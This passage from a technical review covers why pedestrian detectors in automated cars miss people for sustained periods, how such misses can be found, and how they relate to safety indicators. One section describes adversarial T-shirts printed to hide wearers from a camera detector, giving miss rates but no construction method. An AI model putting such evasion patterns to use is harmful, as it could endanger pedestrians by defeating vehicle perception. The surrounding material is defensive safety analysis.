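|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
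| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, even under lighting in which it slowed for plain black clothing. Strips on the joints help human drivers recognise the movement of a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have processed the strips as separate pieces instead of a whole human form, but they could not check this. Each finding that a car never slowed comes from only a handful of runs, because they stopped testing a condition once a car had repeatedly failed to respond.

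Road workers' reflective strips are usually on bright fluorescent fabric, not on black, so AAA tested a fluorescent shirt and trousers that meet the highest American standard for high-visibility clothing. The table shows how often each car warned and how often it avoided the dummy in five night runs.

| Car | Warned, ordinary clothing | Avoided, ordinary clothing | Warned, high-visibility | Avoided, high-visibility |
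|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The clothing made almost no difference across the four cars, which avoided the dummy in 13 of 20 runs instead of 12, but the Accord stopped responding altogether. By day, it had warned about a dummy in the same outfit 1.6 seconds before the predicted collision, so at night it failed to respond for at least 1.6 seconds, or 16 frames at ten frames per second.

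This is strong evidence that the whole system kept failing, but only indirect evidence that the detector kept missing the pedestrian. The sample is also small. A car that responds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about one of every 20 sets of five runs.

### Children and skin tone

Fairness studies compare how often detectors miss different groups of people. They test research detectors on still images, so they measure per-frame recall or precision, not sustained misses.

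The clearest gap is for children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as children or adults, using only images in which pedestrians were at least 50 pixels high and had little or no occlusion. On average, the miss rate was 20.14% higher for children than for adults, a difference that appears to be in percentage points. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found that detectors performed clearly worse on children.

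Height alone might account for much of this gap. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels high at 20 metres, and a child 1.1 metres tall appears 55 pixels high. The crossing detector described earlier missed clearly visible people 50 to 75 pixels high at more than twice the rate of those 75 to 100 pixels high. A detector could therefore miss children more often than adults at the same distance, even if it detected both equally well when they were the same size in the image. A higher-resolution camera would help if size is the cause, while more training images of children would help if the detector has trouble with their proportions or movements.

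The evidence on skin tone conflicts. Li and colleagues found a gap in detection of only 0.44% between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned pedestrians, using 3,513 labels from BDD100K, an American driving dataset. Wilson and colleagues had found a gap in the same dataset in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), and neither time of day nor occlusion explained it. The Wilson study tested only two detectors, both designed for objects in general.

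Lighting may still matter in other settings. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites earlier work in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. But precision is hard to interpret for a group because it depends partly on false detections, which can't be sorted by skin tone.

Li and colleagues found a small gap, but the true gap could be larger. If the labels were split evenly between the two groups and detectors missed 30% of people, chance could move the measured gap by about three percentage points in either direction. The average can also hide a gap that appears only in certain conditions. In the same study, detectors missed women only 1.19% more often than men overall, but the difference was significantly larger at night.

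### Pose and partial occlusion

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* has a much larger sample, with 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Its eight detectors more often missed people who had their legs together, held their arms straight, or were photographed from the side. People with their legs together are usually standing still. Missing people seen from the side is more worrying, because they are often crossing the road.

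The study also compares miss rates when a particular joint is hidden and when it is visible. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding the left ankle raised the miss rate of the detector ALFNet by 28.7 percentage points, while hiding the left eye raised it by only 4.5. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, the increases were 6.4 and 2.1 points. The larger increase for ankles may come from other joints being hidden at the same time, since a parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees and hips too.

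Occlusion is common in real crashes. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, examined crashes in which a pedestrian crossed the path of a car driving straight ahead. The view was obstructed in 41% of 1,017 such crashes in Germany. In Sweden, it was obstructed in 37% of insurance claims where the pedestrian's direction was known, and another 23% had no record of whether it was. Tests with a clear view therefore leave out a large share of dangerous encounters, although these figures don't show whether a detector would have missed the pedestrians.

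Unlike clothing, an obstruction often disappears as the car or the pedestrian moves. Someone who steps out from behind a van may become easy to detect within a few frames. The miss can still be dangerous because the car may by then have almost no time to stop. Neither the miss rates from photographs nor the crash records show how long such a miss lasts.

### People lying down, wheelchair users and large objects

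There is much less evidence about people who are not standing or walking upright. Most pedestrian datasets show mainly upright people, and the production tests described above all used an upright adult dummy. In Japanese crash data for 2012 to 2016, people lying on the road made up only 0.6% of pedestrian casualties but 8.3% of pedestrian deaths. More than 80% of these collisions happened at night, so an unusual posture often coincides with poor light.

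Measuring how often a detector misses one type of pedestrian requires a dataset that includes that type. JAAD, the dataset used for the crossing detector, had no people with disabilities, so the detector's score did not measure its performance on wheelchair users.

Carmakers themselves warn of some of these gaps. Hsu compiled the limitations listed in the owner's manuals of the eleven cars, one of which had none available:

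- Seven mention small people, for example anyone shorter than 1 metre.
- Four mention people who are not upright.
- Four mention luggage or other large objects that a person carries, and one mentions a person pushing an object.
- One mentions wheelchair users.

These warnings in the manuals are not test results, and they don't include miss rates or how long misses last. A manufacturer may list a condition because its system failed there, because nobody tested it, or to limit its liability. So if a manual doesn't mention wheelchairs, that isn't evidence that the car detects them.

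The Tempe crash described earlier involved a woman pushing a bicycle, and the San Francisco crash involved a woman whom another car had just knocked down. Both are evidence of sustained perception failures in automated vehicles. But they are single cases, each with other unusual features, so they don't show how often these vehicles miss people with bicycles or people who have fallen.

### Weak signals, missing examples and unfamiliar combinations

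A detector can keep missing someone because the sensor receives too little signal. A person in black on an unlit road may differ from the background by only a few levels of brightness, and training cannot recover detail that the camera did not record. A simple test for this is to add light. When Kidd and Spivey switched from low to high beams on an unlit road with the dummy in black, the Honda's speed reduction rose from zero to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. Better headlights, or a sensor that does not depend on visible light, would probably help in such cases.

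More street lighting made no difference for the reflective strips, so low light was probably not the main problem there. The strips may have been too bright for the camera, or the network may never have learned to recognize such a pattern as a person.

The second explanation is that the pedestrian is of a type that is rare or absent in the training data. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the well-known example of a system trained on fair-weather data that contains nobody in a yellow raincoat. The system might classify anything yellow as a road sign and fail to detect a person in such a coat, even in perfect light. Hsu's review of eight public pedestrian datasets found that only three included rain and none mentioned snow or fog, which suggests how such a gap could arise.

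Koopman bases the raincoat example on a finding by his own team. An early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. He does not name the system or give a miss rate, and the raincoat is an illustration rather than a reported test. A coat stays yellow from frame to frame, so a sustained miss is plausible, but he does not say how long the misses lasted. The finding does not apply to all later cars, since all four cars in AAA's daytime tests warned about the dummy in fluorescent clothing in every run.

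Ordinary things can also appear in unfamiliar combinations, so collecting more images of yellow coats would not solve every problem of this kind. Koopman asks what happens when a pedestrian wears a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it. The training data may contain thousands of pedestrians and thousands of stop signs, but no pedestrian wearing a stop sign. If the system gives the sign priority over the person, it may report only a sign for as long as the shirt is in view.

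The Accord's results may be a real example. The car responded to high-visibility clothing in every daytime run and to ordinary clothing in most night runs, but never to high-visibility clothing at night. Glare from the reflective material could also explain this. Engineers would need the camera images to find out. The network is the more likely cause if the person's outline is clear in them, and the sensor is more likely if glare has erased it.

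Testing one condition at a time cannot reveal such failures. Euro NCAP is adding more realistic variations to its standard scenarios from 2026, but Petersson and colleagues note that each test will include only one variation. A car could therefore pass one test with roadside clutter and another in the dark, but fail when the two occur together.

### Clothing designed to suppress detection

Some clothing and objects carry patterns designed to stop a detector from recognising the person behind them. Xu and colleagues tested a printed shirt on moving people in *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020). In physical tests, the shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2, a general-purpose detector from 2016, in 57% of video frames.

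That figure is a per-frame miss rate, which does not determine how many consecutive frames are missed. If misses were independent, a 57% rate would produce runs averaging 2.3 frames, and the chance of missing five given frames in a row would be 6%. But the effect depends on distance, viewing angle and how the fabric folds, which change gradually, so the misses could cluster into much longer runs, with steady detection before and after.

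A pattern on a crossing pedestrian's chest may be visible only briefly, because the camera sees the person mainly from the side. The distance also changes in every frame as the car approaches. These changes may interrupt the pattern's effect, but a test with a handheld or fixed camera cannot show whether they do so before the car has to brake. Lidar is another safeguard, because a pattern printed to confuse a camera does not remove the solid shape that lidar measures.

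## How can misses be found when nobody has labelled the road?

A car in traffic has no ground truth to check its detections against, and a pedestrian the detector missed does not appear in its output. To find the miss, engineers need other evidence that a person was there, such as an earlier or later detection or the output of a second sensor. Some of this evidence is available while the car is still approaching the person, and some only after the drive.

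### Gaps in a track

If the detector finds a pedestrian in frames 8 and 13 but not in between, the person was almost certainly there in frames 9 to 12, though perhaps hidden behind something. Software can treat such a gap as a suspected miss.

*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, from 2019, defines a formal test for a miss that lasts a single frame. The confidence score must be at least 0.5 in the frames before and after the miss, and the score in the missed frame must be at most 90% of the score in the frame before it. If we assume high scores for every detection in sequences A and B, the test finds all four of the harmless misses in A but none of the dangerous ones in B, because every missed frame in B is next to another missed frame.

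*Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) describes using a tracker to fill longer gaps. The tracker keeps following an object after the detector loses it, and if the detector finds the object again, the software adds the tracker's boxes for the missed frames. Tracking stops after 50 frames without a detection, or after five if the detector had found the object in only a few frames. At ten frames per second, those limits are five seconds and half a second. The software then discards sequences of fewer than five frames as probable false positives, so it would also discard a real pedestrian who was in view for only four frames.

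Both methods need a detection after the gap, so they can't identify a miss until it is over. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) flags a suspected miss as soon as the tracker predicts an object where the detector reports nothing. Trackers also make mistakes, so a classifier then uses features such as position, size and overlap with nearby detections to separate real misses from false flags. On KITTI, the classifier raised average precision from 0.65–0.87 to 0.87–0.94, depending on the detector. These figures cover only cars, and they measure how well the classifier sorts the flags, not what share of all misses the method finds. The method can't flag an object that the detector has never found, because that object has no track.

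### c-flow

*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) introduces c-flow, a score for checking the detection of pedestrians close to the car. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between one image and the next. A person's apparent motion normally changes gradually, so a sudden change may mean that the person has become harder to detect, for example because they are partly hidden.

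When the detector loses a pedestrian, the software calculates the score in five steps:

1. It collects the person's boxes from the previous five frames, of which at least two must exist.
2. It fits a straight line through the boxes' upper left corners and extends it to the current frame. There it places a box of the same size as the last one.
3. Inside each box, it takes the median horizontal optical flow, u.
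4. It fits a straight line to the values of u and adds up their deviations from it. The total is ε.
5. It calculates Δd, the change in the box's diagonal between the last two frames, because a growing box also changes the flow.

The straight line carries the earlier boxes forward. The optical flow only measures movement inside them. After normalising Δd and ε, the software calculates

c-flow = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δd ÷ ε))

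A score near 1 is meant to indicate a credible detection and a score near 0 a probable miss.

If u rises steadily from 2.0 to 3.0 pixels over six frames, all the values lie on the line and ε is zero. If the last value is 0.5 instead, ε is about 3.6, counting every deviation as positive. A large ε moves the formula's result towards 0.5, not 0, so the very low scores probably depend on the normalisation, which the paper does not specify. An extrapolated box has the same size as the one before it, so Δd is zero before normalisation.

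Lyssenko and colleagues trained the detector RetinaNet on nuImages, a set of labelled driving photographs, and tested it on front-camera video from Argoverse 1.1. Its average precision there was only about 0.35, which suited the researchers because they wanted varied errors. Of 142 pedestrian tracks, 17 contained a miss or a badly placed box less than two seconds before a possible collision.

With a threshold of 0.1, c-flow flagged 88% of the misses in this critical period and at most 1% of the correct detections. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged all misses within one second of a possible collision, 94% of those between one and two seconds away, and at most 2% of the correct detections.

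For these results, the researchers used labelled boxes to locate the missed pedestrians. They then replaced the labels with extrapolated boxes, as a car would have to. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83, and the extrapolated boxes flagged about 97% of the misses that the labelled boxes had.

The experiment compared missed pedestrians with detected ones, but a car's output already shows whether there is a detection in the current frame. The hardest decision is whether a pedestrian who has disappeared from the output is still in view. The experiment did not test this, because it did not compare missed pedestrians with people who had walked behind a van or out of the picture. Optical flow could change suddenly in those cases too, so the false alarm rate in a car could be well above 2%.

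c-flow also works for only part of a sustained miss. By the fifth missed frame in a row, only one of the previous five frames still contains a detection, and the method needs two. At ten frames per second, it therefore covers the first 0.4 seconds, unless the software reuses its own extrapolated boxes. It can't help with a pedestrian the detector has not found yet.

### Disagreement between sensors or detectors

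A second detector can reveal a miss without any earlier detection. Ramanagopal and colleagues used a stereo pair of cameras, which film the road from slightly different positions. Their software calculates how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images, transfers the detections from one image to the other and flags any without a match there.

With the strongest detector tested on KITTI, the tracker check predicted 1,335 misses and the stereo check 1,509, and 493 appeared on both lists. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many misses both checks overlooked. The stereo check found 37% of the misses on the tracker's list. If it also found 37% of all misses, there were about 4,100, and the two checks together found 2,351 of them. The true total could be higher, because the estimate assumes that the checks are independent and cannot account for cars missed in both camera views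 in every frame.

Two cameras running the same network share most of their weaknesses. A camera and a lidar share fewer, because lidar supplies its own light and can detect someone in dark clothing at night. But Motro and Ghosh argue that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, and some of these affect both sensors. A parked van can block both views, and if both training sets lack wheelchair users, both networks may miss them.

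Suppose two channels each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same person is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If every miss has a cause that affects both channels, they always miss the same people, and the chance is one in 100. The table shows what happens in between, for 10,000 pedestrians.

| Share of each channel's misses with a shared cause | Missed by both | Missed by only one |
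|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 198 |
| One tenth | 11 | 178 |
| Half | 50 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 0 |

If only a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the number of people missed by both channels is about 11 times as high as with independent failures. The engineer, who sees only the disagreements in the last column, would see them fall by a tenth and might mistake this for an improvement. If two channels never disagree, they may both be perfect or may miss exactly the same people.

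When only one channel reports a pedestrian, the car can brake immediately, but it will then also brake for false positives from either channel. A second sensor can also prolong a false positive. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes a system that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, to keep tracking vehicles that the ordinary camera's detector has lost. If the original detection was false, noise from the event camera can make the system keep tracking it in later frames.

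Running a second detector on everything also takes computing power. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that tests where an unseen object would change the driving plan, then runs a reference detector on only those parts of the scene. In one nuScenes scene, the first detector missed a car parked partly in the lane, with a person at its open boot, and the planner kept its speed. The reference detector found the car, and the planner slowed down. This method can find an object that has never been detected before, but not one that the reference detector also misses.

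### Labelling in hindsight

After a drive, a slower model can process the whole recording, including frames where the car was closer to the pedestrian. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system from the robotaxi operator Waymo. A detector finds objects by combining five lidar sweeps at a time, and a tracker links the detections. The software then gathers all the lidar points along each object's track, and further networks use them to place the box around the object more accurately.

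Average precision for pedestrians was 78.0 with a single sweep. Using five sweeps and repeated runs on rotated copies of the scene raised it to 81.8, and the last stage of the full system raised it to 82.9. Under a stricter matching rule, that stage added 3.1 points instead of 1.1, so it mainly improved the placement of boxes. At one busy intersection, the full system still missed people who were sitting.

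*Once Detected, Never Lost* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also extends tracks backwards in time. Its tracker keeps each object until it leaves the sensor's range or the recording ends. The tracker predicts the object's position in later frames that have no detection, then does the same for the frames before the first detection. Finally, a network uses the lidar points along the whole track to correct the boxes and give low scores to those that probably contain nothing.

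The test data contained about 450,000 labelled pedestrian boxes. The researchers counted a box as completely missed only if no predicted box overlapped it at all.

| Version | Pedestrian boxes completely missed |
|---|---|
| Offline detector alone | 2.21% |
| With tracks extended forwards | 0.82% |
| With tracks extended in both directions | 0.53% |

Extending the tracks backwards recovered about 1,300 boxes without increasing the share of confident false positives.

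An engineer can use such tracks to measure how late the car's own detector was. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h first detects a woman by the road in frame 40, when she is 20 metres away. The offline model follows her track back to frame 22, when she was 45 metres away and the lidar had already recorded enough points to show a person. The detector missed her for 18 frames, or 1.8 seconds. With the braking and delay assumed earlier, the car had to detect her within 1.6 seconds of frame 22 to be able to stop before reaching her position. If she stayed on the pavement, there is no crash record, but the recording shows that the car could not have stopped in time if she had been standing in its path.

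Hindsight does not reveal every missed pedestrian. Half of the objects that Fan and colleagues' system still missed completely had fewer than five lidar points, and these misses were concentrated in tracks shorter than 2.5 seconds. Someone who steps out from behind a van may leave a track that short. If the offline model never detects a person, it has no track to extend, so the car's detector appears to have made no mistake when it misses them too.

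### Monitors that learn when the detector fails

Other monitors estimate how reliable the detector is in the current conditions instead of looking for a particular person. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a monitor built from fuzzy rules, in which an image can belong to a group to a degree between 0 and 1. Each group has a typical example, and an image's degree of membership is

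membership = 1 ÷ (1 + distance² ÷ spread²)

where the distance is how much its conditions differ from the example and the spread is how varied the group is.

The researchers described photographs from BDD100K by eight conditions, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. They ran the detector YOLOv5 on 6,127 of them and recorded where it missed something. An algorithm then formed ten groups and learned a rule for each. Two of the rules predicted misses, one for dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights and one for certain city streets on overcast days. Engineers can read such rules and exclude these conditions from the operational design domain.

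The researchers then compared the monitor with four others on new photographs from the remaining conditions. Each figure in the table is a share of all the photographs tested.

| Monitor | Miss, flagged | Miss, not flagged | No miss, but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
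| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy-rule monitor raised the fewest false alarms because it raised hardly any alarms. It flagged about 4% of the photographs with a miss, while random guessing flagged half. In a separate test on only about 11 photographs with a vehicle missed directly ahead, it flagged none. The paper's results therefore don't support its claim that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do.

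The researchers attribute the low gain to having already excluded the unreliable conditions, but the detector still missed something in about 40% of the remaining photographs. The figures are also inconsistent. The first two columns should have the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 39.6% to 47.5%.

Monitors that read the detector's internal activations did better than chance, but not well enough to trigger hard braking. The best version of TRIM, Yatbaz and colleagues' lidar monitor, had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a matching single-frame version. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76% of those without one. Because only about 15% of frames had a miss, fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine. Using the detector's own confidence as a warning did worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects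 and therefore have higher top scores.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combined activations from several layers of a camera detector's network and reached an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.91 on KITTI and BDD100K. In two of its examples, an apparent false alarm revealed an object that the human annotators had forgotten to label. But both monitors flag only the frame, so they do not show where the missed object is or whether it is a pedestrian.

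### What can help within the second

A method can help during the approach only if it works without later frames and runs fast enough. The table shows when each method can first give a result, assuming the car has enough computing power.

| Method | Earliest result | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two detections | When the detector finds the person again | People the detector never finds again |
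| Tracker check or c-flow | During the miss | People the detector has not found yet |
| Second sensor or detector | In the same frame | People both channels miss |
| Offline labelling | After the drive | People the offline model never finds |
| Reliability monitor | Before or during the miss | The position of any missed person |

The simpler checks are fast enough that computing time is not their main obstacle. Ramanagopal and colleagues' classifier takes 5 milliseconds per frame, and the final network in TRIM takes 0.16 milliseconds, not counting the time to extract the activations. Fan and colleagues' offline system takes 46 seconds to process a 20-second recording, and it uses future frames, which a moving car does not have.

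The car's response should depend on how specific the warning is. If lidar detects a person the camera missed, the car has a position to brake for. A reliability monitor gives no position, so slowing down early to gain time makes more sense than emergency braking.

Methods that find misses only after a drive can still improve the next software version. When Qi and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on only a tenth of the human labels, its average precision was 64.3. Adding automatic labels produced offline for the other nine tenths raised it to 70.0, close to the 71.2 it reached with human labels throughout. Ramanagopal and colleagues plotted suspected misses on a map of Oxford to decide where to test. Several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar.

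## Why is a new type of pedestrian a safety signal?

Labelling recordings after a drive can reveal missed pedestrians, and it may also show that the car passed a kind of pedestrian its developer had never considered. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). If the car detects this person in every frame and passes at a safe distance, recall stays the same, there is no sustained miss, and nobody is hurt.

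The encounter still matters because the developer's evidence comes from tests on the types of pedestrian that somebody thought to include. A new type shows that those tests were incomplete, and one correct detection does not show how the detector would respond to the same person at night or half hidden by a van.

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even if it harmed nobody, because a growing fleet is less likely to keep avoiding harm by luck. If a situation injures someone once in 50 times, a fleet that encounters it twice a year will probably have no injuries from it that year. A fleet a hundred times as large would average four injuries a year.

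### From a metric to an indicator

A safety performance indicator shows a developer when part of the safety case may be wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines it as a metric and a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. The metric must be measured, not calculated from theory. It supports the claim as long as it stays on the right side of the threshold. If it crosses the threshold, which the paper calls a violation, the claim is false.

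They give "1% false negatives on camera #1" as an example of a metric that is not yet an indicator. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where it drives. If a lidar finds 99 of every 100 people the camera misses, the two sensors together miss one person in 10,000. If it finds only half, they miss one in 200.

An engineer could turn the metric into an indicator by starting from the claim that the two sensors together miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. If the lidar finds 99% of the pedestrians that the camera misses in tests, the threshold for the camera's miss rate is 1%. A measured camera miss rate of 1.3% would then falsify the claim, unless the lidar had improved since those tests.

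Metrics without a threshold or a claim can still be useful. Koopman and Kane call them key performance indicators. One of their examples is how smoothly the car takes corners, which affects passengers' comfort but may have little to do with crashes.

### Two indicators for missed pedestrians

*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) sketches a small safety case for the claim that the system avoids pedestrians. Three narrower claims support it, namely that the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it can't manoeuvre. A developer could monitor the detection claim with two indicators.

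| | Sustained misses | New types |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Longest time for which the detector misses a visible pedestrian in the car's path | New pedestrian types per million km |
| Threshold | The time budget, meaning how long a miss can last before the car can no longer stop | X, chosen by the developer |
| Claim that a violation falsifies | The car detects pedestrians in time to stop | The training and test data cover the pedestrians the car will meet |

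Suppose X is 2, and a fleet meets nine new types in its first million kilometres. The detector finds all nine people immediately, so the first indicator holds. The second is violated because the developer wrongly claimed that the data covered nearly everyone the cars would meet.

The nine detections are weak evidence that the detector will find the next new type of pedestrian. A detector that misses 28% of pedestrians of new types would still find nine in a row about one time in 20. Recall on the developer's test set doesn't help predict this either, because the set included none of these types.

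The first indicator can also fail while the second holds. A detector might miss an adult in an ordinary dark coat for two seconds, even though such coats appear thousands of times in the training data, and the car may then be unable to stop in time.

### What the standards require

Chapter 16 of UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous products, is about safety performance indicators. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), the chapter requires developers to include these indicators in the safety case, collect data on violations and use the data to improve the product. Developers also have to use other data to check how well the indicators predict trouble.

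The chapter distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of crashes, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of danger before anyone is hurt. According to one of its notes, relying on lagging indicators alone is not acceptable. A count of new pedestrian types is a leading indicator.

This outline sets no limit on new types and prescribes no way to count them. UL says the standard contains no performance criteria and does not define what passes or fails, so a developer has to choose X and defend the choice. UL also describes the standard's topic lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add whatever matters for their product and its operational design domain.

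ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, for example because its perception is not good enough. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, developers first verify that the system handles the hazardous scenarios they know about. They then search for unknown ones. Each one they find becomes a known scenario, which they have to assess and, if necessary, change the system to handle. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that is still unknown. If the remaining risk is small enough, they accept it. Otherwise, they change the system and repeat the process.

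Track tests and simulations contribute little to that last estimate because, as Koopman (2018) points out in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, they test only what somebody has already thought of. The estimate has to come from open roads, where the developer does not choose the pedestrians.

### Estimating how many types are still unseen

A list of the types a fleet has met does not directly show how many it has yet to meet. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have appeared only once:

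chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all encounters

We can see why this works by removing one encounter from the records and checking whether its type still appears. The type disappears only if it was recorded exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 100,000 encounters and 40 types have appeared exactly once, removing each encounter in turn would make a type disappear 40 times in 100,000, or one in 2,500. That is also the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type.

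If the fleet meets two pedestrians per kilometre, it can expect a new type about every 1,250 km, or 800 per million km at the present rate. The rate will fall as the list of known types grows. Chance could easily have moved the count of 40 by a dozen in either direction, so the true rate could be between about one new type in 1,900 pedestrians and one in 3,600.

If no type has appeared exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. A different calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose the developer fixes the list of types, and the fleet then has 100,000 further encounters without a new one. If each encounter has a chance p of being a new type, the probability of such a run is

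(1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003, so with 95% confidence, at most about three encounters in 100,000 are of a new type. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters.

At two pedestrians per kilometre, 100,000 encounters take only 50,000 km, and the limit corresponds to 60 new types per million km. To support a lower threshold, the fleet has to drive further without meeting a new type:

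| Threshold X, new types per million km | Distance without a new type |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50,000 km |
| 10 | 300,000 km |
| 1 | 3 million km |
| 0.1 | 30 million km |

Software engineers have long used similar reasoning to estimate how many faults remain in a program from how often they find new ones. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) applies this reasoning to automated driving. If surprises have been rare, they will probably stay rare in the near future, but only if engineers are "really looking" for them.

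### Why fixing types one by one can be slow

The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined chance of meeting any unseen type, but not how many such types there are. A chance of one in 2,500 could come from a single type that the fleet has not yet met or from thousands that are each extremely rare. The number of types determines how much a developer gains by fixing each one as it appears.

In his 2018 slides, Koopman compares two invented cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The developer then fixes every type of surprise found in the tests.

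| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each type occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types seen during testing | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | No known surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second case, the developer fixes about 1,000 types, and the car still encounters new types almost as often as before. Halving that rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the rare types are so numerous that together they make up much of the total.

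Both fleets record 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing, so their overall rates are the same, but they differ in how many types appear only once. With 100 types, each appears about ten times, and almost certainly none appears just once. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next surprise will be a new type is therefore close to zero with 100 types and about 99% with 100,000.

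Real pedestrians probably fall between these extremes. A few missing types, such as people in raincoats, may account for many encounters, and fixing those would bring a large improvement. After that, progress slows by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail, which nobody appears to have measured for pedestrians. Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives two more reasons to doubt that developers can catch every case. Ordinary things combine in a practically unlimited number of ways, and new training data does not always fix the problem it was collected for. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end networks make bad behaviour harder to correct but calls this speculation.

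The argument is weaker if the detector handles most new types well. Koopman counts unsafe surprises in both cases, and a person with a disco ball is one only if the detector fails. Suppose a fleet meets 800 new types per million km, the detector misses 5% of them for longer than the time budget, and 1% of those people are in the car's path. That gives 0.4 dangerous misses per million km. A developer could reduce this number by improving how the detector handles unfamiliar people in general, even if the list of types is never finished.

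*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), also by Koopman, concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never be enough, and that cars will need to cope with situations nobody foresaw. One way to do this is to enable the car to recognise unfamiliar input.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector compares the car's sensor data with the network's training data. The simplest kind treats low confidence from the network as a sign of unfamiliar input. This often fails because networks tend to be overconfident about things they have not learned. Other detectors measure how far the network's internal activations are from those produced by the training images.

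Koopman illustrates the difficulty with a car trained only on dry and wet roads. A frozen road is unlike both, so a distance measure should flag it. A damp road lies between the two, so the measure may miss it, even though the car has not learned to drive on it. The measure could also miss the pedestrian with a stop sign on their T-shirt, because every part of the image resembles something in the training data.

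SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system described earlier, uses a third method. Its filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Borg and colleagues trained it on the same pictures as the pedestrian detector. It compresses each image by almost 97%, into 1,024 numbers, so it can only rebuild images well if they follow patterns it has learned. The software then calculates

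reconstruction error = average of (original pixel value − rebuilt pixel value)²

and rejects the image if the error exceeds 0.004. The developers set this limit so that the number of images rejected from their validation data roughly matched the number of true outliers in it. They switched the filter off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were very unreliable.

The detector does not miss every unfamiliar pedestrian, and some of the pedestrians it misses look ordinary. It may find a person with a disco ball but miss someone in a grey coat. LFA, the 2026 monitor covered in the previous section, therefore looks for signs of failure in the detector's activations instead of testing whether the image is new. Its results on ordinary driving images do not show how well it would recognise a type of pedestrian absent from the training data.

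### The construction worker in SMIRK

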